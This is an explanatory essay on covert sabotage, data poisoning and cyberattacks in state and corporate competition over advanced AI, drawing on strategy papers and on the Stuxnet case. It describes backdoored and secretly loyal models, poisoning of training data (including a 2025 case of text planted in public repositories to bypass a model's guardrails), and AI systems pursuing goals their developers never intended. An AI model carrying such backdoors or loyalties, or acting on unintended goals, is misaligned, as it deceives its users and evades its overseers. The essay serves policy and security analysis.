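# Covert sabotage, poisoning and cyber operations between states and firms that compete over advanced AI

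## What counts as covert sabotage in a contest over AI?

Covert sabotage in a contest over artificial intelligence is deliberate damage to a rival's AI work by a state or firm that does not intend to acknowledge its role. The target may be software, a building, a supply of chips or a person. Intelligence services have long sabotaged weapons programmes, most famously with Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment. AI became a potential target once strategists began to argue that it could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader's aims. A rival that expects this outcome has a motive for a preventive attack, meaning an attack now because the other side will be stronger later.

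The best-known account of such attacks is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They rank the ways one state might disable another's attempt to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They also argue that the threat of sabotage deters such attempts, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

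### The parts of an AI project

Developers train AI models like the one behind ChatGPT on an immense number of examples from across the internet, after removing duplicates and filtering harmful material. Much of this text is on public web pages and code repositories, so an outsider can add to it without breaking into anything.

The developer then feeds the data to the model in a long computation called pre-training, which is what people usually mean by a training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Chips and computing capacity are usually called compute. A run on this scale depends on the factory that made the chips, the data centre that houses them, and a steady supply of power and cooling. A saboteur could target any of these.

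The model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths slightly. The resulting numbers are the weights, and they make up the finished model. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying for the training run. An intruder can also change how the model behaves by altering them.

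Pre-training produces a broad but unpolished "base model". In post-training, developers refine it by training it on smaller, selected sets of examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This stage needs less compute and more human labour than pre-training. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that most post-training data comes from private sources, so tampering at this stage generally requires an insider.

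Deployment means putting the model to use, either within the company that built it or for outside customers. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own servers and let customers send questions and receive answers. Even then, a competitor can collect the answers and train a second model on them, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have used it to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples.

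Every stage also involves engineers who hold the passwords and executives who can override the security rules. A rival can recruit, extort or harm these people.

### Espionage, sabotage, subversion and open attack

Computer security specialists sort threats by the property an attacker violates. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system, and availability means that the system works when its owner needs it. In Banerjee and Aarne's examples for AI, an attacker violates confidentiality by stealing a model's weights, integrity by planting hidden behaviour in a model, and availability by flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding.

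Espionage breaches confidentiality by taking information, but leaves the original in working order. Sabotage damages the integrity or availability of data or systems, and may require espionage beforehand to find out where to strike.

An attacker can tamper with the model itself to sabotage or subvert it. Model sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Model subversion leaves its abilities intact but makes it serve the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne think model sabotage is fairly easy to catch because a weakened model does badly in ordinary performance tests, but a subverted model may pass them all.

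Subversion of an AI model varies in sophistication. The crudest form is a steady political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when the model meets a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound software for everyone except one government's contractors. The most advanced form is a secret loyalty, a disposition to advance one party's interests across many situations without a trigger. Backdoors already exist, but secret loyalties of this sort are a forecast.

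Subversion can do harm even where there is none. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, observes that China might plant a backdoor in an American model or merely claim to have done so, and that either could stop the United States from trusting its own systems in sensitive work. ("ASI" in his title is artificial superintelligence.)

"Poisoning" has two senses, and both belong to this subject. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a model's training data, which can weaken or subvert the model. Poisoning in the ordinary sense means deliberately harming a person with a toxic substance. The second sense matters here because states that want to stop a weapons programme have sometimes targeted its scientists, and AI also depends on a limited number of specialists.

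An open attack needs no special definition. The sponsor uses force or a cyberattack and does not try to hide behind anyone else.

### Covert, clandestine and deniable

Officials use "covert" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it just means secret. DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a report for the US Congress, explains that covert operations conceal the sponsor, while clandestine ones typically conceal the act. Copying a rival's model weights without anyone noticing would be clandestine. A fire at a data centre would be covert if the state that ordered it hid its role, even though the fire itself was visible.

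US law defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the United States intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. The definition excludes intelligence collection and "traditional military activities". If an intelligence agency and a military unit carried out very similar cyberattacks on the same data centre, the law might therefore class only the agency's as covert action. The definition is too narrow for a general account of rivalry over AI because it covers one government and no companies.

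An operation traditionally counts as covert if its sponsor has plausible deniability, meaning that the sponsor can disown it without being plainly contradicted by evidence. A US directive of 1948 required that the government be able to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" for its covert operations. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that practice seldom matched this standard. They distinguish between whether the sponsor's role is apparent and whether the sponsor acknowledges it, which the older definition does not. An operation is plausibly deniable when the sponsor's role is neither apparent nor acknowledged. In many operations the role has been apparent but unacknowledged, including the American landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014, which the Kremlin at first denied.

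Cormac and Aldrich therefore propose defining covert action as unacknowledged activity, which is the more useful definition for AI. A company whose training run failed might be almost certain which government was responsible, and the government might even want the company to know. The government's silence would still help both sides avoid a public confrontation. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out or ordered an attack, is separate from whether anyone admits to it.

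### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from mild to severe, with thresholds between them. Nuclear strategists drew up such ladders so that neither side would misread the other's moves. Hendrycks and colleagues want the AI powers to do the same, and give an example with five rungs.

Espionage is the lowest level. It includes reading a developer's workplace messages, hacking its employees' devices and spying on its facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this easy because, they say, one previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most companies.

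Covert sabotage includes hidden attacks that degrade a training run and cyberattacks that make GPUs fail more often. Hackers might do this from outside, or insiders might tamper with training data, weights or chip factories. The attackers want the model to finish training but turn out mediocre.

Sabotage past the overt sabotage threshold causes visible damage. The attacker deletes code, or uses a cyberattack to disable a data centre or the power plant that supplies it. "Overt" here describes the damage, not who caused it. Even a very visible cyberattack is covert action in Cormac and Aldrich's sense if its sponsor never admits to it.

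The next threshold is the use of kinetic attacks. These use physical force, such as missiles or bombs, whereas non-kinetic attacks work through software, data, supply chains or influence. At this stage a state strikes data centres or their power plants, which Hendrycks and colleagues think is probably unnecessary. The final threshold leads to broader hostilities, with large-scale attacks on many data centres and threats against assets unrelated to AI.

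The ladder oddly puts the theft of model weights above the covert sabotage line, alongside attacks on training, although theft leaves the victim's copy intact and is espionage by any ordinary definition. The reason for this placement may be that stolen weights can eliminate a rival's lead as effectively as a ruined training run. Anyone using the ladder to choose a response would need to decide whether theft is sabotage, because treating it as sabotage could lead to a harsher one.

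### Delaney's six tactics

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compiled his own list of tactics, drawing partly on *Superintelligence Strategy*. For simplicity he writes of China attacking the United States, though he thinks similar reasoning applies with the roles reversed or with Russia in China's place. He orders the tactics from least to most severe and expects those at the bottom of the list to be much less likely than those at the top. The table places them on the ladder. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not mention every tactic, so some placements are inferences from its wording.

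| Tactic, from most to least likely (Delaney) | Place on the ladder (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres | Covert or overt sabotage, depending on whether the damage shows |
| Unattributed sabotage of data centres, for instance by hired criminals | No single rung: the sponsor is hidden, but the means are physical |
| Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers | Not on the ladder |
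| Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid | Kinetic attack |
| Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure | Broader hostilities |
| High-altitude nuclear detonations that destroy electronics across the continental United States | Broader hostilities |

The list omits espionage, which fits Delaney's question of whether China would act to delay American AI development by at least six months. He expects cyberattacks first mainly because states already treat them as normal, while physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects lie far outside current norms. The United States might also mistake a conventional long-range Chinese missile for a nuclear attack, because it apparently could not tell which kind of warhead the missile carried.

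The two rankings differ most over hired violence. Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder climbs from hidden acts to visible ones and then to physical ones, which suggests that physical acts are not covert. But the hired criminals Delaney describes might covertly cut fibre-optic cables, damage a grid connection or blow up a data centre. Calling such attacks "non-kinetic" because no army took part would obscure the physical damage. Killing a researcher is also hard to classify, because it uses force against a person but damages no equipment. A cyberattack on a cooling system poses a similar problem, since it is carried out through software but may break machines.

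States do hire criminals for violence abroad. *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the 'New Threat' Environment*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how the US charged three people in January 2024 over a murder-for-hire plot against an Iranian dissident and his companion. The commentary attributes the plot to Iran's intelligence ministry. The case is unrelated to AI, but it involves the arrangement Delaney has in mind.

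### Who might act, and what has happened so far

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with AI models, because they have the money, the skilled staff and a record of attacks on other strategic technologies. The main deterrent is the risk of exposure and retaliation. Insiders come next, and may be working for a foreign service or for themselves. They include executives, who could plant a secret loyalty in their own company's model. Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist groups and AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. They leave out ordinary cybercriminals, since corrupting a model earns less than ransomware does. A state can remove that obstacle by hiring criminals as contractors.

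Firms are the main targets, and they can also be attackers. They can use distillation to gain from a rival's model without damaging it, so covert distillation is closer to espionage than to sabotage.

Data poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. The researcher acted alone, not for a rival state or company, so the case is evidence that a model can be poisoned through public repositories, but it is little evidence of whether governments are doing this.

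Physical attacks on data centres have also happened in open war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf. Amazon said that two data centres in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The outages disrupted banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that it had aimed at Amazon's infrastructure, so the attack was not covert. It was also not part of a race to build AI, since Iran was firing on the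 Gulf states in retaliation for the American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, as Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reports.

There is no confirmed public case of a state or a rival firm covertly degrading another's training run. The usual precedents, Stuxnet and the Triton malware that targeted industrial control systems, come from other fields. Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to sabotage AI models at the capability levels of the time, because the United States and China were not yet in an urgent race towards human-level AI and AI was not yet instrumental in developing weapons. They expected that AI could become central to weapons in the near future, and that states would then turn to sabotage.

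## Why would a powerful actor prefer secret attacks to open war?

A state that fears losing the AI race can negotiate with the leader, race harder, steal the leader's work, sabotage it or go to war. Covert sabotage is attractive only if the state badly wants to slow the leader and expects the alternatives to turn out worse. States have also long gone to war to stop a rival before it grows too strong, and political scientists have a well-developed theory of such wars.

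### Why a peaceful bargain can fail

War destroys things that both sides value. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that both states would therefore do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement a war would produce. Anyone who thinks that rational states go to war has to explain what stops them from making that deal.

Fearon gives the example of two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. It is therefore worth $30 on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both players prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The same reasoning applies if states A and B dispute something worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and war would inflict losses of a on A and b on B. If both states judge a gamble by its average result, they prefer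 any peaceful split that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and it widens as the losses from war grow.

States may miss the range of deals both prefer to war because they hide information from each other. If both players are sure they would win, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Talking may not correct the mistake, because each side gains from exaggerating its strength, and a state that explained how it planned to win might spoil the plan. AI developers guard their methods and unreleased models, so rival governments could easily misjudge each other's strength.

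States may also refuse a deal because they do not trust each other to keep it, and no court or police force can make them. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it creates the motive for preventive attack. A rising state would like to offer concessions to a rival that might attack it now, but the rival knows that the rising state will have reason to demand better terms once it is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's account to superintelligence and finds commitment problems the more dangerous of the two obstacles.

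To illustrate the motive, suppose that everything in dispute is worth 1 a year, that both sides value next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, and that a war would do the declining state damage worth 1. Holding everything for ever is then worth 10. If the declining state has an even chance of winning today, fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If it waits and its chance drops to 20 per cent, a war next year will be worth only 2 − 1 = 1, so the rising state can then leave it only 0.1 a year without provoking a fight. Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the declining state attacks now. If its chance dropped only to 45 per cent, waiting could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, and a deal would be possible.

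Fearon's general condition for a preventive attack is δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, b is the harm that fighting would do to the declining state, and δ is the weight both sides put on next year (0.9 in the example). Roughly, the declining state attacks if the power it expects to lose is large relative to that harm.

Fearon argues that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the First World War by itself, since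 they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands.

A laggard in AI could be in the same position. Delaney doubts that the United States could commit in advance not to exploit a decisive strategic advantage, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work on it once it had one. One remedy he considers is to write into the specifications of American AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a new AI without that safeguard. He suspects the United States would be reluctant to accept such strict limits.

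Sharing the technology is another possible remedy, since Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving away some of its new strength. But the leader would then face its own commitment problem, because a state that received chips or model weights could bargain harder the next time. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when it refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more. The two countries went to war. Powell (2006) shows that the same basic mechanism underlies both this problem and preventive war.

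The numerical example shows the appeal of sabotage, although Fearon does not discuss it. If cheap sabotage kept the declining state's chance of winning from falling below 45 per cent, that state would no longer need a war. But the commitment problem would remain, because the rising state could rebuild, and its rival would then have to sabotage it again or face the original choice.

The incentive to attack depends on what leaders expect AI to do. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that would make such an attack more or less likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025). He asks whether it is wise to persuade policymakers that powerful AI will change the world, because policymakers who believe this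 have more reason to attack.

### What nuclear weapons change

Open war between nuclear powers would be enormously destructive, and Fearon doubts that AI will change that. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he says he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, is unlikely to let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in one blow or shield itself completely from nuclear attack. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation it could never rehearse. A determined enemy could also get around a missile shield, for instance by smuggling in bombs. Even North Korea, with its tiny economy, is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons.

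Open attack is also not very practical without nuclear weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland with conventional weapons.

Strategists have long argued that if nuclear-armed rivals are each confident that the other will not start a nuclear war, both may feel freer to use lesser forms of violence, such as proxy wars, subversion and sabotage. They call this the stability-instability paradox. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, is certain that some attacks on AI projects would be too subtle, limited or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response. He adds that nobody is likely to know the exact threshold in advance.

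That uncertainty limits how far a saboteur can rely on the paradox. As Delaney notes, AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack on it as more aggressive than the attacker intended.

Nuclear weapons also weaken the motive for sabotage. If a nuclear-armed state will remain safe from conquest even after its rival builds AGI, it loses less by coming second. Fearon therefore sees less reason for costly or extreme measures to stop a rival from building AGI first. The paradox matters most to a state that trusts its arsenal to deter an invasion but fears domination by other means, such as economic pressure or manipulation of its politics.

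Rivals also fought covertly before nuclear weapons existed. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union all intervened in the Spanish Civil War of the 1930s, and Germany worked hard to hide its part. Fear of a large conventional war can evidently be enough to make states act covertly.

### Secrecy as a way to keep a conflict small

During the Korean War, between 40,000 and 70,000 Soviet personnel secretly flew combat missions or served in anti-aircraft units. Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 enemy aircraft. American intelligence soon discovered them, but the US government kept quiet. According to a review in Lawfare, the secret lasted until officials declassified many documents half a century later.

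Carson (2018), in *Secret Wars*, explains this silence as a shared effort to avoid escalation. If the American public had known that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, hawkish politicians might have demanded a wider war. Secrecy also let each government show the other restraint. The Hudson Institute's review of the book, also titled *Secret Wars*, explains that by accepting the disadvantages of intervening covertly, a state shows that it cares more about keeping the conflict limited than about winning. An adversary that discovers the intervention and says nothing shows the same restraint.

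Other major powers almost always detect covert interventions, according to a notice of the book in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*. This supports Cormac and Aldrich's point that an operation can be useful when it is obvious but unacknowledged.

Carson tested the theory on wars in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. The political scientist John Schuessler reports in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020) that the theory correctly explained both the decision and the reasons behind it in 12 of 16 interventions. That is a good result, but all the cases are military interventions in wars already under way, and peacetime sabotage of a rival's technology may work differently. If the target were AI development, the victim would probably be a company that answers to staff, customers and investors, so its government might find it hard to keep the attack quiet.

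Two of the reviewers raise objections that matter even more for AI. Dan Reiter argues that a covert operation has to stay fairly small, which makes it inadequate for some goals. For example, when American forces reached the Chinese border in 1950, China could achieve its aims only by sending an army too large to hide. Schuessler suspects that states fight in secret when their interests are moderate and they can tolerate losing.

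If Schuessler is right, Carson's theory fits the early part of an AI race better than the end. Early on, a state that wants to narrow a commercial or military gap can tolerate failure and has good reason to keep its attacks quiet. Later, a state may expect the rival's next training run to end its own independence. Preventive attack is most tempting then, but the state could not tolerate failure and would care much less about keeping the conflict small, so it would have less reason to attack covertly.

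### The economics of sabotage

Economists study sabotage as part of the theory of contests, in which competitors spend resources they cannot recover to win a prize. Edward Lazear, who wrote about sabotage between competing workers in 1989, defined it as any costly action by one worker that harms another's output (quoted in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the research by Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015). If the prize goes to whoever finishes ahead, a competitor can win by doing better or by making the others do worse. An earlier version of the survey (Chowdhury and Gurtler, 2012) says a competitor can harm a rival by making its efforts less effective, making them more expensive, or denying it resources. In AI, these might mean corrupting a developer's training data, forcing it to pay for heavy security, and cutting off its chips.

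In a simple model of how much sabotage a competitor would choose, two evenly matched rivals compete for a prize, and luck helps decide the winner. The prize gap W is the difference in value between winning and losing, and s is the amount of sabotage. The probability density g(0) measures how much one more unit of sabotage improves the saboteur's chance of winning when the two are level. It is high when small margins decide the result and low when luck dominates. The saboteur expects a penalty of P per unit, allowing for the chance of getting caught. Carrying out the sabotage also takes effort equal to k·s²/2, so each unit is harder than the last.

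One more unit of sabotage brings a benefit of W·g(0) and costs P + k·s. The saboteur does best to continue until these are equal, which gives

s = (W·g(0) − P)/k

or no sabotage at all if the result is negative. The table works this out for illustrative numbers, with g(0) = 0.1 and k = 2.

| Prize gap (W) | Expected penalty per unit (P) | Sabotage chosen (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 3 |
| 200 | 4 | 8 |
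| 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 5 |

A penalty of 10 stops sabotage when the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes is 100, but a gap of 200 requires a penalty of 20. A punishment that deters sabotage in a contest over an ordinary product may therefore do little when competitors believe the winner will dominate the world.

The rivals in this model also harm themselves. If both choose the same amount of sabotage, the effects cancel out and each still has an even chance of winning. If the penalty is 4, the prize gap is 100 and the loser gets nothing, each spends 21 on sabotage and gains 29 on average. With a prize gap of 200, each spends 96 and gains only 4. Both would benefit from a ban on sabotage, but states would face the commitment problem again because nobody could enforce the ban.

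Chowdhury and Gürtler report that when more than two people compete, they aim most sabotage at the most capable competitors. People who expect sabotage also put less effort into their own work, and the most capable may decide not to compete. For AI, this suggests that the leading project would be the main target, and that the threat of sabotage could slow the race even if no attack succeeds.

Saboteurs seldom leave records, so researchers have relied mostly on laboratory experiments and sport, which are far removed from international politics. One survey of Australian employees found that they helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. An employer who notices this can narrow the gap in pay or punish offenders, but Chowdhury and Gürtler note that a war has no organiser to set such rules.

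### Stealing instead of breaking

In the contest model, setting the leader back is as good as catching up by the same amount. In practice, sabotage only delays a rival, whereas theft provides a working AI model. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and use it better. China would then prioritize espionage, and attacking American developers would be counterproductive. Sabotage could also end successful spying, since a company whose training run fails has a reason to search its systems for intruders.

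Similarly, Delaney argues that the United States may never gain a lead large enough to justify an attack if AI improves fairly slowly, or if China can keep stealing weights while American systems are improving themselves. But he adds that China has less compute and might fall behind even with the same models. Restrictions on China's access to chips might therefore make theft less useful to China and sabotage more tempting.

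The choice also depends on what the laggard fears. Stolen weights offer some protection against a rival that would use AI to dominate others, but none against an AI that escapes human control. Delaney lists this loss of control among the reasons China might feel threatened by an American project. A government with that fear would want to stop the project, and a second copy of the model would add to the danger.

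### Weak signals and the cost of exposure

A state that sabotages a rival in secret may fail to show how determined it is. Fearon argues that states have reason to bluff, so they may have to do something that carries a real risk of war to convince others. An unexplained equipment failure does not show that determination. The victim may blame an accident or another country, and even if it guesses correctly, it may not know what the attacker wants it to do. Secret sabotage can still delay a project, but it is a poor way to persuade a government to change course. Even a government that recognises the attacker may draw the wrong lesson, since Carson's argument implies that it could take the secrecy as a sign of restraint.

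Mueller observes that the attacks easiest to hide or deny may achieve less. Delaying the victim briefly might not be worth the risk, while a long delay would lead the victim to investigate.

If the attacker is exposed, the victim has evidence of hostile intent. Mueller argues that if a rival can trace a preventive action, it may conclude that the attacker is preparing for war or is a threat it must weaken. He advises states to avoid such actions unless they are confident that the gain is worthwhile and are ready for the consequences of exposure. Jessica Weeks argues in Goddard's roundtable that voters may also punish an elected leader for evading checks and balances, even if they would have supported the operation. How much the risk of exposure deters attackers depends partly on how often exposed operations lead to retaliation.

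### How firms differ from states

Fearon compares states to two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can trust a truce, because the victim of a surprise attack would be dead and unable to retaliate. A state that loses a training run can usually retaliate, so restraint between states is somewhat easier than the comparison suggests. Restraint is easier still between firms in the same country, because they are subject to the same legal system. The victim can sue, prosecutors can charge the executives responsible, and employees can report what they know, all of which raises P in the contest model.

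Firms also have less to gain than states from crippling a rival. A company with several close competitors shares the benefit with the rest, whereas a state with a single serious rival keeps most of it. Losing a market hurts a firm but rarely threatens anyone's physical safety. Companies can get much of what they want openly, by hiring a rival's staff, buying the business or cutting prices. If they act covertly, copying a rival's model through distillation is likely to benefit them more than damaging it.

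Commercial sabotage does happen, however. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe how John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company in the 1890s, employed salesmen to follow his rivals' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. His men did not have to promote his machines, because stopping customers from buying a rival's machine let him sell to them later.

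A company becomes more like a state if a government protects or directs it. Foreign courts may be unable to reach its executives, which lowers the expected penalty for an attack. The victim's government may treat the attack as an act of the state behind the company. A firm that believes it is close to superintelligence may also see the prize as a state would. Mueller notes that most of his analysis of preventive attack applies to AI companies attacking commercial rivals.

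## What has covert sabotage of weapons programmes achieved?

Strategists who expect sabotage in an AI race reason mostly from attacks on nuclear programmes, above all Stuxnet. Stuxnet probably broke hundreds of machines inside a guarded Iranian plant, and no government has officially acknowledged it. Yet Iran's output of enriched uranium grew while it was active, and researchers disagree about whether the attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme at all.

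### Stuxnet

Centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that concentrate the type of uranium reactors and bombs need. By 2009 Iran had installed thousands of them at Natanz, in groups of 164 called cascades. The model it used, the IR-1, was fragile. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected the plant, said up to a tenth of the machines could fail each year in normal use.

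The New York Times attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel in 2012. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange between the political scientists Lindsay and Kello, Lindsay cites a report that the Bush administration authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet may have used only part of that money, but the sum excludes the staff, equipment and experience that American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had. Lindsay adds that the attack followed years of planning and reconnaissance.

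An early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying so many that the operators became suspicious. A later version made centrifuges spin at the wrong speeds, hid this from the operators, and waited weeks between attacks. The designers seem to have wanted Iran to blame a series of puzzling failures on its own poor machines. The control system had no internet connection, so the software had to arrive on a removable drive, and Iranian staff may have carried it in unknowingly.

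*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) gives the best public estimate of the damage, based on the IAEA's quarterly reports. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009, its highest number up to then. Iran replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010. The trouble was worst in one section of 18 cascades. Twelve of these were enriching uranium in June 2009 but only six in November, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18.

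Albright and his co-authors considered Stuxnet a possible but unproven cause of the centrifuge failures. Settings in the code closely matched those of the IR-1 centrifuge, but they could not confirm that Natanz used the electrical equipment that the code checked for. Bad manufacturing might also explain the failures, but not why the machines ran for so long before breaking. In November 2010 President Ahmadinejad said that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The head of Iran's atomic agency claimed that his staff had caught the software before it did any harm.

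By then the operation was no longer secret. A Belarusian antivirus company had found the software in June 2010, after it spread, apparently by accident, far beyond Natanz. Security specialists around the world analysed it and published fixes, which Iran received free of charge. Lindsay thinks Iran's defences had been poor until then, because it had kept default passwords and had not fixed publicly known flaws.

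### How much time did Iran lose?

Albright and colleagues found that Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly during the months when its centrifuges were breaking. Their institute concluded in February 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the enrichment plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of uranium, according to a report in the Iran Times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* reports that the security company Kaspersky suggested Stuxnet might have set Iran back five years or more, but the inspection data do not support a delay anywhere near that long.

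A rough estimate can assume that all 8,692 centrifuges would otherwise have been enriching at the same rate. If 1,000 of them had stood idle for a full year, Iran would have lost 11.5 per cent of a year's output, or about six weeks of work. If all 1,804 centrifuges in the 11 disconnected cascades had stood idle for a year, the loss would have been about 11 weeks. The true loss could be higher, because engineers also had to search for the fault and may have put off installing new machines. It could also be lower, because many of the centrifuges were not enriching anyway and Iran replaced the broken ones fairly quickly.

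Stuxnet's drain on Iran's spare parts may have mattered more than the delay it caused. The institute estimated that Iran had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges. Iran had already deployed about 9,000 and lost another 1,000 to routine breakage, which left enough for between 2,000 and 5,000 more. Losing 1,000 to Stuxnet would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve.

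Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, is more sceptical. She calls the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the version of Stuxnet released in 2009 was neither very effective nor well timed. She grants that enrichment might have grown even faster without it. She and Albright's group agree that output rose, but differ over how much it would have risen without the attack, which nobody can observe.

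She also thinks that Stuxnet may have helped Iran on balance, if Iran wanted a bomb. In her view, it taught the Iranians to protect their facilities, and it led other countries to believe the programme had suffered a major setback, so Iran could make progress with less attention. The second claim is less convincing than the first, because foreign governments could read the same IAEA reports that she did.

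The longer-term effect is hard to see. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. The institute also quotes Lindsay's view that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down". Iran agreed to freeze parts of its nuclear programme in November 2013, in an interim deal with six world powers.

Lindsay (2013) argues that an attack as complex as Stuxnet demands resources that mainly strong states have, and adds only marginally to their power. He therefore disputes the popular idea that hacking lets weak countries attack strong ones cheaply. Langner (2013), a security expert who analysed the code, concludes in *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* that, on the contrary, cyberweapons work and will matter greatly in future wars. He has a point about the engineering, because Stuxnet showed that software could reach an isolated plant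 and that an early version could stay hidden there for years. But Lindsay has the better evidence on whether the attackers gained anything of strategic value.

Lindsay has since argued that Stuxnet was only one part of two decades of secret campaigns, according to a notice of a talk at the Hertie School. The wider effort to stop Iran also included the killing of nuclear scientists. Albright suspected that a blackout at Natanz in April 2021 had destroyed more centrifuges, because they break if they lose power suddenly. Accounts of the damage conflicted, as Zetter explains in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Iran responded within days by enriching uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to the level a bomb requires than it had reached before. A long campaign may delay a programme more than a single attack can, but it also gives the target repeated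 reasons to speed up.

### Spoiled goods: Farewell and the pagers

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a Soviet intelligence officer whom the French code-named Farewell, began giving France thousands of documents about the Soviet effort to steal Western technology. France told the United States what Soviet agents were looking for, and American officials decided to let them find versions with built-in faults.

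Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed the sabotage plan, wrote in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996) that doctored computer chips got into Soviet military equipment and that flawed designs disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. However, Weiss was judging his own scheme and gave no figures for how much it set the Soviet Union back.

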